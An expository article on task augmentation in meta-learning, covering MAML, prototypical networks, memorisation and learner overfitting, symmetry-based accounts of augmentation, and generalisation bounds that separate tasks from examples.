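# Task augmentation in meta-learning: the analogy with data augmentation and where it breaks

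## What does a meta-learner learn from, and how does it overfit?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a model trains on many small learning problems, called tasks, so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. An ordinary image classifier trains on only one task, such as telling cats from dogs. Hoppmann and Scholz point out in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the classifier's test score doesn't show whether it could tell cats from horses, even though both tasks require much the same skills. A meta-learner trains on a family of such tasks to learn what they share. This approach is most appealing where data on any single case are scarce, for instance in medicine or when a robot has to learn from a few demonstrations.

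Meta-learners can overfit their training tasks, much as ordinary models overfit their training examples. One remedy is task augmentation, which creates additional training tasks by transforming, relabelling or combining existing ones. It is named after data augmentation, a standard remedy for ordinary overfitting, and is justified by an analogy between tasks and datapoints. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, wrote that meta-learning in effect "treats entire tasks as training examples". How far the analogy holds depends on what a task contains and what the model does with it.

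### Tasks and episodes

Formally, a task is a probability distribution over labelled examples, together with a loss function that scores predictions. Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner (2026) give a definition of this kind in *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning*, and add that in practice the learner never has the distribution. The learner has a finite sample, split into a support set, which the model adapts to, and a query set, which is used to score the adapted model. A support set and a query set from the same task make up an episode.

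Suppose a task is to sort photographs into five classes: dog, teapot, violin, owl and bus. The support set holds one labelled photograph of each, so five images in all. The query set holds other photographs of the same five things, say fifteen of each, and the model has to label all 75. The labels are just the numbers 1 to 5, and in this episode "dog" happens to be number 3. This is 5-way 1-shot classification. In general an N-way K-shot task has N classes and K support examples per class, which makes N × K support examples, and a model that guesses gets 1/N of the queries right, here 20%. (Papers do not agree on the letters. Some write K for the number of classes.)

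Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) introduced episodes of this sort in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* so that training conditions would match test conditions. A model that will be tested on learning from five images should train by learning from five images, with different classes each time. They also built *mini*ImageNet, which has 100 image classes with 600 small colour photographs each and became a standard benchmark. The usual split gives 64 classes to training, 16 to validation and 20 to testing, so every class in a test episode is new to the model.

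Training and test tasks are assumed to come from the same source, called the task distribution. For *mini*ImageNet, a task is made by picking five classes at random, numbering them at random, and drawing some of their images. The assumption is a little strained here, because training tasks use 64 classes and test tasks use 20 others. It holds only if both pools are seen as samples from a wider population of classes. Vinyals and colleagues noticed this problem and warned that a model stops working once the test tasks diverge far enough from the training tasks.

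### The training objective

What a meta-learner should minimise is its expected query loss, after adaptation, over the whole task distribution. Nobody knows that distribution. So, as Yao, Huang and colleagues explain in *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (2021), common practice puts an average over $n$ training tasks in its place:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(\phi_i;\, Q_i), \qquad \phi_i = \mathrm{Adapt}(\theta, S_i).$$

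Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters shared by all tasks, $S_i$ and $Q_i$ are the support and query sets of task $i$, and $\phi_i$ is the model after adaptation to $S_i$. The inner loop computes $\phi_i$, and the outer loop updates $\theta$ using the query losses of many tasks. The outer loop therefore optimizes $\theta$ for performance after adaptation, whether or not $\theta$ performs well without it.

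Methods differ mainly in what they put in the place of "Adapt". In MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, Finn and colleagues use plain gradient descent, and what the outer loop learns is a starting point for it. One training step goes like this:

1. Draw a small batch of tasks. On *mini*ImageNet four is a typical number.
2. For the task with the dog and the teapot, run the network with weights $\theta$ on the five support images, compute the loss, and take a gradient step: $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; S)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size. Some implementations take several such steps.
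3. Run the network with the adapted weights $\theta'$ on the 75 query images and compute the loss there.
4. Once every task in the batch has its query loss, add the losses up and move the starting point itself: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(\theta'_i; Q_i)$, with a second step size $\beta$. Then throw the adapted weights away and draw new tasks.

The gradient in step 4 is a little unusual. The loss depends on $\theta'$, but the update applies to $\theta$, so the calculation has to go back through the inner gradient step. For a single inner step the chain rule gives

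$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta'; Q) = \left(I - \alpha \nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; S)\right)\nabla_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}(\theta'; Q),$$

which contains second derivatives of the support loss and costs an extra backward pass through the network. A cheaper variant, first-order MAML, leaves the bracket out. It is still in use: *Hierarchic-EEG2Text* (2026), a study of decoding text from brain recordings, relies on it.

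When MAML works as intended, the network with weights $\theta$ classifies the queries with close to chance accuracy, because $\theta$ doesn't encode that "dog" is number 3 in this task. The network learns this numbering in one or a few gradient steps on five labeled images.

Prototypical networks, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) presented in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, do without gradient descent in the inner loop. A neural network $f_\theta$ turns each image into a vector, its embedding. The prototype $c_k$ of class $k$ is the average of the embeddings of that class's support images. To classify a query image $x$, the method measures the distance $d$ from its embedding to every prototype and converts the distances into probabilities:

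$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d(f_\theta(x), c_k))}{\sum_{k'} \exp(-d(f_\theta(x), c_{k'}))}.$$

In the 1-shot example there is nothing to average, so the owl prototype is the embedding of the one owl photograph. Suppose the query is a second owl photograph, whose embedding lies at squared distance 1 from that prototype and 3, 4, 4 and 6 from the other four. The formula gives "owl" a probability of about 0.81, so the loss for this query is −ln 0.81, or roughly 0.22. The outer loop changes the weights of $f_\theta$ to lower the average loss over the queries, which tends to move the embeddings of the two owls closer together and those of the other classes farther away. The method classified 49% of queries correctly on 5-way 1-shot *mini*ImageNet tasks with new classes. For that test, Snell and colleagues trained with 30 classes per episode instead of five, departing from the rule that training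 should match testing. They suspected that harder episodes force the network to make finer distinctions.

*AbICL* (2026), a paper on ranking antibodies, still sorts meta-learning methods into families along these lines, with prototypical networks among the metric-based methods and MAML among the optimisation-based ones. The remaining family consists of models that take in the support set through memory or attention, such as the transformer that Woerner and colleagues built. It receives the labelled support images and the unlabelled queries as one sequence and outputs the query labels in a single pass without changing its weights, which is now called in-context learning.

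### Two kinds of overfitting

An ordinary classifier overfits when it fits its training images closely but does much worse on new ones. Data augmentation counters this by adding modified copies of the training data. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after it is rotated by ten degrees or cropped a little, so the copy can join the training set under the same label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation*, trace the technique back to LeNet, an early network whose developers added distorted copies of the training images. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet benchmark and got 76% accuracy with random crops and left-right flips, compared with 69% without them.

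A meta-learner can also fail in a way this account doesn't cover. In the example of the five photographs, suppose each class had kept the same number in every training task, so that "dog" is always 3 and "bus" is always 5, and each episode includes one of the classes assigned to each number. The network could then ignore the support images, learn an ordinary classifier that maps any dog to 3 and any bus to 5, and do well on the queries of every training task. In a test episode with five unfamiliar classes, nothing in its weights determines which number belongs to which class, and training never gave it a reason to get that information from the support set.

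This is memorisation overfitting, a problem first set out in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines complete memorisation as the case where the prediction $\hat{y}$ carries no information about the support set $S$ once the query input $x$ and the shared weights $\theta$ are known: $I(\hat{y}; S \mid x, \theta) = 0$, where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Memorisation is harmful only when the model needs the support set, and not just the query input, to solve new tasks.

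Random numbering of the classes prevents the shortcut. Rajendran and colleagues illustrate why with two tasks, one in which the right output is 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat, and another in which the numbers are swapped. A model that uses only the photograph gives the same answer in both tasks, so it gets exactly half of the answers right. Only the support set shows which task is in play. Tasks like these, which no single fixed function can solve together, are called mutually exclusive. Few-shot image benchmarks usually renumber the classes in every episode, so their tasks are mutually exclusive by default. The numbering makes no difference to a prototypical network, which compares queries with support images and uses the numbers only as names for prototypes.

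Many problems do not have labels that can be renumbered arbitrarily. Yin and colleagues' main example is pose prediction, where each task concerns one object. The input is a grey-scale picture of the object, turned to some angle, and the label is that angle relative to a reference orientation, which is different for every object and isn't shown in the picture. For a new object, a model has to infer the reference from the support set, where pictures come with their angles. But with only 50 training objects, a network can recognise each one, store its reference angle in the weights and answer every training query from the picture alone, and standard methods often did this. Another of their examples is a system that suggests prescriptions, with each patient as a task and the patient's past responses to medicines as the support set. Shuffling would destroy the real relationship between symptoms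 and medicines, but without it, the system can learn to identify the training patients and ignore their histories.

The usual checks can easily miss memorisation overfitting. A network that has memorised the reference angles may do well on new pictures of the training objects, so detecting the problem requires held-out tasks rather than held-out examples from training tasks. Training loss does not help much either, because Yin and colleagues found that networks that memorised had a lower training error than networks that adapted.

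The other kind is learner overfitting. The model does use the support set, and it adapts well to the training tasks, but its way of adapting does not carry over to new tasks. For example, a prototypical network's embedding might separate the 64 training classes cleanly but put two of the test classes almost on top of each other. The network still compares queries with prototypes correctly, but it confuses those two classes. Rajendran and colleagues, who separated the two kinds, regard learner overfitting as the meta-learning version of ordinary overfitting. It can occur whether or not the tasks are mutually exclusive.

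The literature uses the term "learner overfitting" inconsistently. *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting* (Gogoi, Tiwari and Verma, 2024) cites Rajendran and colleagues for the distinction, but describes learner overfitting as occurring within a single task, when the adapted model fits the support examples and gets the task's queries wrong. That is a real problem when the support set is five images, but it is a different one, and it can occur as easily on a training task as on a new one. Below, "learner overfitting" always means that adaptation works on the training tasks and fails on new ones.

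With MAML, one can distinguish memorisation from learner overfitting by scoring the model on training queries before and after the inner loop. High accuracy before adaptation points to memorisation. If adaptation markedly raises accuracy on the training tasks but accuracy on new tasks stays poor, the problem is learner overfitting. Rajendran and colleagues ran this check on a version of *mini*ImageNet with fixed groups of classes and fixed labels. Every run overfitted, but some memorised and others showed learner overfitting, even though they differed only in random seed. Fixed labels do not always lead to overfitting, though. On Omniglot, an easier benchmark of handwritten characters, MAML with fixed labels still reached 98% accuracy on new tasks, which Rajendran and colleagues attributed to sufficient training data.

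## In what sense is a task a datapoint?

The argument for task augmentation starts from the resemblance between two formulas. A supervised learner, such as an ordinary image classifier, draws $m$ labelled examples from a data distribution and minimises its average loss on them:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(f_\theta(x_j),\, y_j).$$

The meta-learning objective is also an average, but each of its $n$ terms is the query loss of a whole task after adaptation. The parts of the two objectives correspond almost one for one:

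| Supervised learning | Meta-learning |
|---|---|
| a datapoint $(x_j, y_j)$ | a task, represented by an episode $(S_i, Q_i)$ |
| the data distribution | the task distribution |
| the prediction $f_\theta(x_j)$ | the adapted model's predictions on $Q_i$ |
| the loss on one label | the loss on all the query labels of the task |
| the number of datapoints, $m$ | the number of training tasks, $n$ |
| a test on new datapoints | a test on new tasks |

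The match in the top row is imperfect because the learner sees a datapoint in full but sees a task only through a finite sample of examples. A training set of 1,000 tasks might have ten examples per task or ten thousand. The supervised objective has no counterpart to the number of examples per task, and generalisation bounds have to treat it separately from the number of tasks.

### The argument by analogy

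These correspondences suggest the following argument:

1. A meta-learner minimises an average loss over training tasks, just as a supervised learner minimises an average loss over training datapoints.
2. A supervised learner with too few datapoints overfits them, and data augmentation reduces the overfitting.
3. So a meta-learner with too few tasks should overfit the tasks, and task augmentation should reduce that overfitting.

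Yao, Zhang and Finn (2021) write in *Meta-Learning with Fewer Tasks through Task Interpolation* that meta-training, by analogy with supervised training, "treats tasks as data samples", so its success relies on a large number of diverse tasks. Their example of a field without enough tasks is medical imaging, where privacy concerns make it impractical to collect data on many diseases.

Gogoi and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument. Ordinary training estimates the most probable parameters given the datapoints, and meta-learning estimates the most probable shared parameters given a collection of whole datasets. They conclude that "tasks in meta learning are analogous to datapoints in machine learning". More varied tasks should therefore reduce overfitting in meta-learning, as more varied images do in ordinary training. However, their own method adds random noise to the gradient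 steps instead of making new tasks, on the ground that this has much the same effect as making the tasks more diverse. This uses the analogy loosely, because a noisy gradient step adds no new support or query examples.

Rajendran and colleagues compare meta-augmentation, which turns one task into several, to data augmentation, which turns one example into several. But ordinary augmentation changes the input and keeps the label, whereas for meta-learning they recommend keeping the inputs and changing the labels, to get several tasks from the same pictures. So the analogy doesn't settle which changes to make, even among its supporters.

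### One function with two inputs

Rajendran and colleagues also give a more general description that doesn't use the words "task" or "example". A meta-learner takes in a support set and a query input and returns a predicted label, so it can be written as a single function, $\hat{y} = F_\theta(S, x)$. MAML's gradient steps and a prototypical network's distances are different ways of computing $F_\theta$. The function is trained on ordinary input-output pairs, where the input is $(S, x)$ and the output is $y$. The episode with the dog and the teapot supplies 75 such pairs, all with the same $S$.

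In this description, memorisation overfitting is a familiar fault in which the function relies on one of its inputs and does not use the other, because the first was enough to get the training answers right. In the pose problem, the support set is the redundant input. In learner overfitting, which is even more familiar, $F_\theta$ is right on the training pairs and wrong on pairs from new tasks.

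The two-input description also fixes a problem in Gogoi and colleagues' version, where they define overfitting as fitting all the datapoints, or all the tasks in meta-learning, with a single function. A supervised learner should fit all its datapoints with one function, and it overfits only when that function also fits the noise. A meta-learner should also fit all its tasks with one function, provided that the function depends on $S$ and not only on $x$.

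For $F_\theta$, a datapoint is instead a query together with its support set, and a benchmark contains a vast number of these. CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of small colour photographs, has 64 training classes with 600 images each. That allows 7,624,512 choices of five classes and, for each choice, $600^5$ different one-shot support sets, or about $6 \times 10^{20}$ in total. But these support sets all reuse the same 38,400 images, so they are far from independent.

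Ni, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Data Augmentation for Meta-Learning*, measured how much each ingredient matters. They trained a few-shot classifier on CIFAR-FS, cutting down one ingredient at a time, and tested it on 5-way 1-shot tasks:

| Training data | Accuracy on new classes |
|---|---|
| everything | 71.7% |
| only 13 fixed groups of five classes, still using every class | 68.2% |
| only five images per class available as queries | 60.3% |
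| only five images per class available as support | 71.0% |

Cutting millions of class combinations to 13 lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, which supports the claim that too few tasks hurt. But limiting the query images lowered it by more than 11 points, so the number of class combinations is a poor measure of how much a meta-learner has to learn from.

If the meta-learner is a function of $(S, x)$, then task augmentation is data augmentation for that function, with transformations that may act on $S$, $x$ and $y$ together. For example, renumbering the classes changes the labels in $S$ and the target $y$ in the same way and leaves the images unchanged. Whether task augmentation should help depends on why data augmentation helps.

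### Why data augmentation works

One explanation is symmetry. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, consider a set of transformations that leave the data distribution unchanged. Left-right flips are a good approximation: a photograph of a dog facing left is about as likely as the same photograph with the dog facing right. Write $X$ for a datapoint with its label, $gX$ for a transformed copy, and $f(X)$ for any quantity computed from the datapoint, such as the loss of some fixed model. Now replace $f(X)$ by its average over all the transformed copies, $\bar f(X) = \mathbb{E}_g f(gX)$. If the symmetry is exact, then

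$$\mathbb{E}\,\bar f(X) = \mathbb{E}\,f(X), \qquad \mathrm{Var}\,f(X) = \mathrm{Var}\,\bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{Var}_g\, f(gX).$$

The equation on the left holds because $gX$ has the same distribution as $X$, so every transformed copy gives the right answer on average. The equation on the right splits the variance of the loss into the variance between photographs and the variance between versions of the same photograph. Averaging removes the variance between versions, which makes the estimate less noisy without adding bias.

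Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an unknown list of 100 numbers that reads the same forwards and backwards, observed once with independent noise of variance 1 on each number. Using the observation as the estimate gives an average squared error of about 1 per number. Averaging the observation with its reversal combines two independent errors for each number, and in their simulation this reduced the squared error to about one half.

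This carries over to neural networks because flipping each image at random before every gradient step amounts to stochastic gradient descent on the averaged loss. Augmented training therefore replaces each datapoint's loss $\ell$ with its average $\bar\ell$. Chen and colleagues found that flips and crops raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and that the gain was larger when they trained on only half the images.

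This result does not show that augmentation always reduces variance. The equations concern the loss of a fixed model, or the average of an estimator's outputs over transformed datasets, but in practice people fit one model to the augmented data. Chen and colleagues prove that such a fitted model also has lower variance, but only for large samples and under technical conditions. Huang, Orbanz and Austern (2022), in *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes*, prove that for non-linear estimators the variance can rise even if the symmetry is exact. They found that augmentation could make estimates more variable even in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Neural networks are far from linear, so symmetry is a good reason to expect a gain from augmentation but does not guarantee one.

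### Renumbering the classes is a symmetry

The same argument applies to tasks if $X$ is a whole episode and the transformation renumbers its classes consistently across the support and query sets. Few-shot image benchmarks number the classes at random, so all $5! = 120$ numberings of five classes are equally likely, and renumbering does not change the distribution of episodes. This symmetry is cleaner than any that holds for photographs, since even a left-right flip reverses any writing in the image.

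Suppose that every task is to tell dogs from cats, and that in the true task distribution either animal may be number 1. The training set, however, happens to contain only episodes where the dog is number 1. Compare two models:

- A memorising model ignores the support set and gives "dog is number 1" a probability of 0.99. Its loss on a training query is −ln 0.99, or 0.01.
- A comparing model matches the query to the support pictures and gives the right answer a probability of 0.75, whatever the numbering. Its loss is −ln 0.75, or 0.29.

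Training on the original episodes favours the memorising model. Adding the renumbered copies, in which the cat is number 1, reverses this. The memorising model's loss on the copies is −ln 0.01, or 4.61, which raises its average loss to 2.31, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by guessing. The comparing model's loss stays at 0.29. The memorising model would also have a loss of exactly 2.31 on the true task distribution, so its low loss before augmentation was misleading and came from relying on an accident of numbering.

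The variance equation shows that renumbering removes the variation between numberings of the same classes but not the variation from the choice of classes. A benchmark with 64 training classes still has 64 however many times they are renumbered.

If a model already gives equivalent answers under every numbering, $\mathrm{Var}_g f(gX)$ is zero and averaging has no variance to remove. This is true of prototypical networks and matching networks, an earlier method that also compares queries with support examples. Rajendran and colleagues trained both on their fixed-group version of *mini*ImageNet, with and without renumbering inside the groups. Renumbering left accuracy unchanged at 32.5% for prototypical networks and 33.8% for matching networks, but it improved MAML's accuracy.

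MAML lacks the symmetry because it learns a separate starting vector of output weights for each class number, so "dog" starts from one vector as class 1 and another as class 3. Ye and Chao (2021), in *How to Train Your MAML to Excel in Few-Shot Classification*, ran 2,000 five-way test tasks under all 120 numberings. For one-shot tasks, the best numbering beat the worst by about 15 percentage points on average. The numbers are arbitrary, so that spread is noise. They fixed this by learning a single starting vector and copying it to all five positions. This makes the numbering irrelevant and also rules out memorisation, because the model can't tell the five outputs apart before adaptation.

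Building a symmetry into the model is thus an alternative to augmenting for it. Woerner and colleagues do this for their in-context learner by giving each class a label code drawn at random from a fixed dictionary. They prove that renumbering the classes renumbers the distribution of the model's predictions in the same way. *Context-Aware Meta-Learning* (2023), whose model also takes in the support set as a sequence, adds the requirement that the prediction should not depend on the order of the support examples. This symmetry is also exact, because a support set has no order.

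### Upside-down cars widen the distribution

Other kinds of task augmentation are different. Ni and colleagues describe flipping every car image top to bottom and treating the result as a new class, "upside-down car", which can then appear in training tasks alongside dogs and teapots. The original benchmark would never produce such a task. Adding it widens the task distribution, in the sense that training now covers tasks that had no chance of appearing before. (Rajendran and colleagues use "widening" more broadly, for renumbering as well.)

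Rotating an image can either add an example to an existing class or create a new class. A picture tilted by ten degrees stays in its old class. Liu, Chao and Lin (2020), in *Task Augmentation by Rotating for Meta-Learning*, rotate images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and argue that whether the results belong to the original class or a new one depends on how similar they are to the originals. They treat the rotated images as new classes but give these less weight than the real ones, since rotated images rarely occur in the original data. Ni and colleagues offer a similar rule of thumb that transformations that change the image distribution a lot are better for making new classes, while those that preserve it are better for varying the images within a class.

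Changing labels can also widen the task distribution. In one of Rajendran and colleagues' experiments, each task is a sine wave, $y = A\sin(x - \phi)$, with its own height $A$ and phase $\phi$. They make new tasks by adding the same random number to all of a task's labels, which moves the wave up or down. Every wave in the original family is centred on zero, so the shifted waves lie outside it, but they still improved MAML's adaptation. In pose prediction, adding one random angle to all of an object's labels is equivalent to choosing a different reference orientation for it. This is an exact symmetry only if every reference orientation was equally likely originally.

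For a transformation that is not an exact symmetry, Chen and colleagues show that augmentation still removes variance but can add bias. The possible bias grows with the distance between the estimates computed from original and from transformed data. A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows what this means for tasks. Suppose someone wants to estimate a fixed model's average loss over the original task distribution from $n$ independent training tasks. Losses vary between tasks with a standard deviation $\sigma = 0.2$. Each task gets one transformed copy, whose loss varies just as much and has a correlation $\rho = 0.5$ with the loss on the original. If the transformation is a symmetry, the copies are as hard as the originals on average. If it is a widening, suppose that the copies are harder by $b = 0.05$. The expected squared error of the estimate is $\sigma^2/n$ without the copies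 and

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2n} + \frac{b^2}{4}$$

with them, where $b = 0$ for a symmetry. In units of 0.0001 this gives:

| | 8 tasks | 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| no augmentation | 50 | 6.3 |
| copies from a symmetry | 38 | 4.7 |
| copies that widen the distribution | 44 | 10.9 |

The symmetry cuts the error by a quarter regardless of the number of tasks. Widening helps with 8 tasks but hurts with 64, because adding tasks shrinks the variance but not the bias. Widening breaks even at $n = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/b^2$, which here is 16 tasks. By this calculation, widening helps when tasks are scarce, and the less the new tasks resemble the old ones in difficulty, the fewer tasks it takes before widening stops helping.

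The calculation probably overstates the harm of widening, for two reasons. First, it measures the error in the estimated loss, but training only needs to pick the right model. If upside-down cars add 0.05 to the loss of every model, the bias has no effect, because it matters only where it changes the ranking. Second, the calculation takes the original task distribution as the target, but a few-shot benchmark tests on classes that are absent from training. A wider set of training classes might resemble the test classes better than the original 64 do, in which case widening would reduce the error on the test classes.

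Theory about ordinary datapoints also gives widening some support. Huang and colleagues find that augmentation can help without symmetry. For linear estimators, such as an average, it lowers the variance exactly when the transformations do not increase the variance of the data. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) analyses networks in which only the last layer learns, and allows transformations that change the data distribution. On synthetic data, augmentation substantially reduced the variance over a broad range of settings, and the bias did not necessarily rise steadily, as intuition suggests it would. The datapoints in this theory are drawn independently, but the tasks of a few-shot benchmark share classes and images, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to upside-down cars.

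## How do generalisation bounds count tasks and examples differently?

A generalisation bound limits how far a model's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. In meta-learning, the learner has only a sample of examples from each task, so these bounds count tasks and examples separately. Having more of one does not always make up for having too few of the other.

Ordinary supervised learning has the simplest bound. Take one fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1, and $m$ independent examples. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the examples,

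$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the gap is at most 0.039, and halving it takes four times as many examples. The gap is larger if the learner has searched through many models, because a wide enough search finds some that fit by luck. The VC dimension is a standard measure of how wide the search is. It is the largest number of points that the available models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for any three points that are not all on one line, but not for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. The gap grows roughly with the square root of the VC dimension and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, $m$.

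### Two-level sampling

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, set up the framework that most later bounds for meta-learning share. Baxter calls the task distribution an environment. In one of the paper's examples, the environment is handwriting recognition, and each task is to tell one character from all the others. A processing step that straightens tilted characters would help with every such task, so a learner could discover it on some characters and use it on the rest. The training data arise in two stages:

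1. Draw $n$ tasks independently from the task distribution.
2. From each of these tasks, draw $m$ labelled examples independently.

Here $n$ is the number of tasks and $m$ is the number of examples per task, though some papers use $n$ for the examples. The data form a table with $n$ rows and $m$ columns. A table with 100 rows and 50 columns holds 5,000 examples but only 100 draws from the task distribution.

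Baxter's learner uses this table to choose a set of models, and a good set is one that contains an accurate model for most tasks. The main theorem gives conditions under which the error measured on the table is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value for every set the learner might choose:

$$n \ge \max\left\{\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8C}{\delta},\; \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}, \qquad m \ge \max\left\{\frac{256}{n\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8C_n}{\delta},\; \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

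$C$ measures how many meaningfully different sets of models the learner can choose from, and $C_n$ measures how many meaningfully different ways there are to give each of the $n$ tasks its own model from one common set. The condition on $m$ has $n$ in a denominator, so more tasks can reduce the number of examples needed per task. But the condition also requires $m$ to be at least $64/\varepsilon^2$, however many tasks there are. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this floor is 6,400 examples per task. These conditions are sufficient and may be far from necessary, but the floor is not only an artefact of the proof. For neural networks whose tasks share one set of features, Baxter shows that about $a + b/n$ examples per task are enough, where $a$ is the number a task would need if the right features were already known, and $b$ measures how many feature sets the learner has to choose from. For features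 that take only two values, Baxter also proves a lower bound of the same form. More tasks shrink the $b/n$ term, but every task still needs about $a$ examples.

The guarantee applies to the average error over the task distribution. If the best model in the chosen set has an average error of 0.05, up to a fifth of the tasks could still have an error of 0.25.

### Where the two terms come from

Most bounds for meta-learning add two terms to the training error, one for tasks and one for examples. To see why, let $A$ be whatever the meta-learner has learned about how to adapt, such as MAML's starting point, and define three quantities:

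- $R$ is the average loss on new examples of a new task, after $A$ has adapted to $m$ examples of that task. This is what matters in the end.
- $\hat R$ is the average loss on the training tasks, scored on the same $m$ examples that $A$ adapted to.
- $\tilde R$ lies between them. It is the average loss on the training tasks, scored on fresh examples.

Adding and subtracting $\tilde R$ splits the total gap in two:

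$$R - \hat R \;=\; \underbrace{(R - \tilde R)}_{\text{task gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\tilde R - \hat R)}_{\text{example gap}}.$$

If $A$ is fixed, $\tilde R$ is the average of $n$ independent numbers, one per training task, each with expectation $R$. The task gap is the error of this average, so it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Evaluating on a million fresh examples from each training task would not remove the gap, because the learner would still have seen only $n$ tasks.

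The example gap concerns only the training tasks. Suppose each task's examples are numbers scattered around that task's centre with variance 1, and adapting means predicting the average of the $m$ examples. With $m = 5$, the expected squared error on those same five examples is $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$, because the average is closer to the numbers used to compute it than to new ones. On new examples from the task it is $1 + 1/5 = 1.2$. The expected gap is 0.4 in every task, so averaging over ten million tasks leaves it at 0.4. With 50 examples per task it falls to 0.04. The task gap shrinks with more tasks instead. If the true loss varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.6, the task gap is typically about 0.06 with 100 tasks and 0.006 with 10,000, whether each task has five examples or fifty.

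The meta-learner chooses $A$ after looking at the training tasks, so a proof has to allow for the size of that search, as in supervised learning. Yin and colleagues do this by applying a standard bound to each source of error and adding the probabilities that each bound fails. *Margin-Based Transfer Bounds for Meta Learning with Deep Feature Embedding* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses a different midpoint, the expected training error on a new task, and also ends up with one term in $1/\sqrt n$ and one in $1/\sqrt m$. For 5-way classification, with the margin parameter equal to the largest score the network can output, its term in $1/\sqrt m$ stays above 1 until every task has more than three million examples. Since the loss never exceeds 1, the bound guarantees nothing before that, though it still describes how the two gaps scale.

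### A bound with both terms

PAC-Bayes bounds are usually tighter. The learner outputs a probability distribution over models instead of a single model, and another distribution, the prior, must be fixed before anyone sees the data. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero if the learner's distribution is the same as the prior.

Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert (2024), in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*, apply this idea to whole learning algorithms, so that it covers methods as different as MAML and prototypical networks. Leaving out the averages over random choices of algorithm and prior, their bound is

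$$R \;\le\; \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{alg}} + \ln(4\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{alg}} + D_{\text{prior}} + \sum_{i=1}^n D_i + \ln(8mn/\delta) + 1}{2mn}}.$$

$D_{\text{alg}}$ is the divergence between the distribution over algorithms after training and the one fixed in advance. $D_i$ measures how far the model adapted to task $i$ has moved from a prior over models shared by all tasks, and $D_{\text{prior}}$ is the penalty for learning that prior from the data.

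The square root with $2n$ below the line is the task term, and $m$ does not occur in it. The other square root is the example term. Its denominator contains $n$ as well, which suggests that more tasks would shrink it, but its numerator contains a sum of $n$ divergences. Dividing that sum by $2mn$ leaves the average divergence per task divided by $2m$. With $D_{\text{alg}} = D_{\text{prior}} = 10$, every $D_i = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, all invented for illustration, the terms come out as follows:

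| Tasks $n$ | Examples per task $m$ | Task term | Example term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With five examples per task, a hundred times as many tasks cut the task term to about a ninth but barely changed the example term, which can't fall below $\sqrt{2/10} = 0.45$ here. The table keeps $D_i$ fixed, though, and more tasks may reduce the example term by lowering $D_i$. If the tasks have a lot in common, a prior learned from many of them is close to what each one needs, so the adapted models don't have to move far from it.

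Zakerinia and colleagues also calculated their bound for a small problem with two-dimensional linear classifiers and five examples per task. With 10 tasks, the bound fell below 1, where it starts to guarantee something. None of five earlier bounds did so with fewer than 20 tasks.

Recent work still counts tasks and examples separately. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, measures complexity by mutual information and allows new tasks to come from a different distribution than the training tasks. For supervised tasks, the bound has one term for the information the shared parameters contain about the training data, one for the information each adapted model contains about its own task's examples, and one for the mismatch between the two distributions. The term for the adapted models is again a sum over $n$ tasks divided by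 $nm$, so it shrinks only with $m$, while the mismatch term doesn't shrink with either count.

### When a task does behave like a datapoint

In the example with the scattered numbers, the example gap arose because the learner was scored on the same five numbers it had adapted to. If it is scored on a sixth number instead, the expected loss is 1.2, which is the quantity of interest. A query set serves the same purpose as the sixth number. The adapted model has not seen the query examples, so its loss on them is an unbiased estimate of its loss on the whole task, even if there is only one query. Each training task then contributes one unbiased score, and for a fixed $A$ the simple bound for supervised learning applies with tasks in place of datapoints. The gap is at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, which does not depend on $m$.

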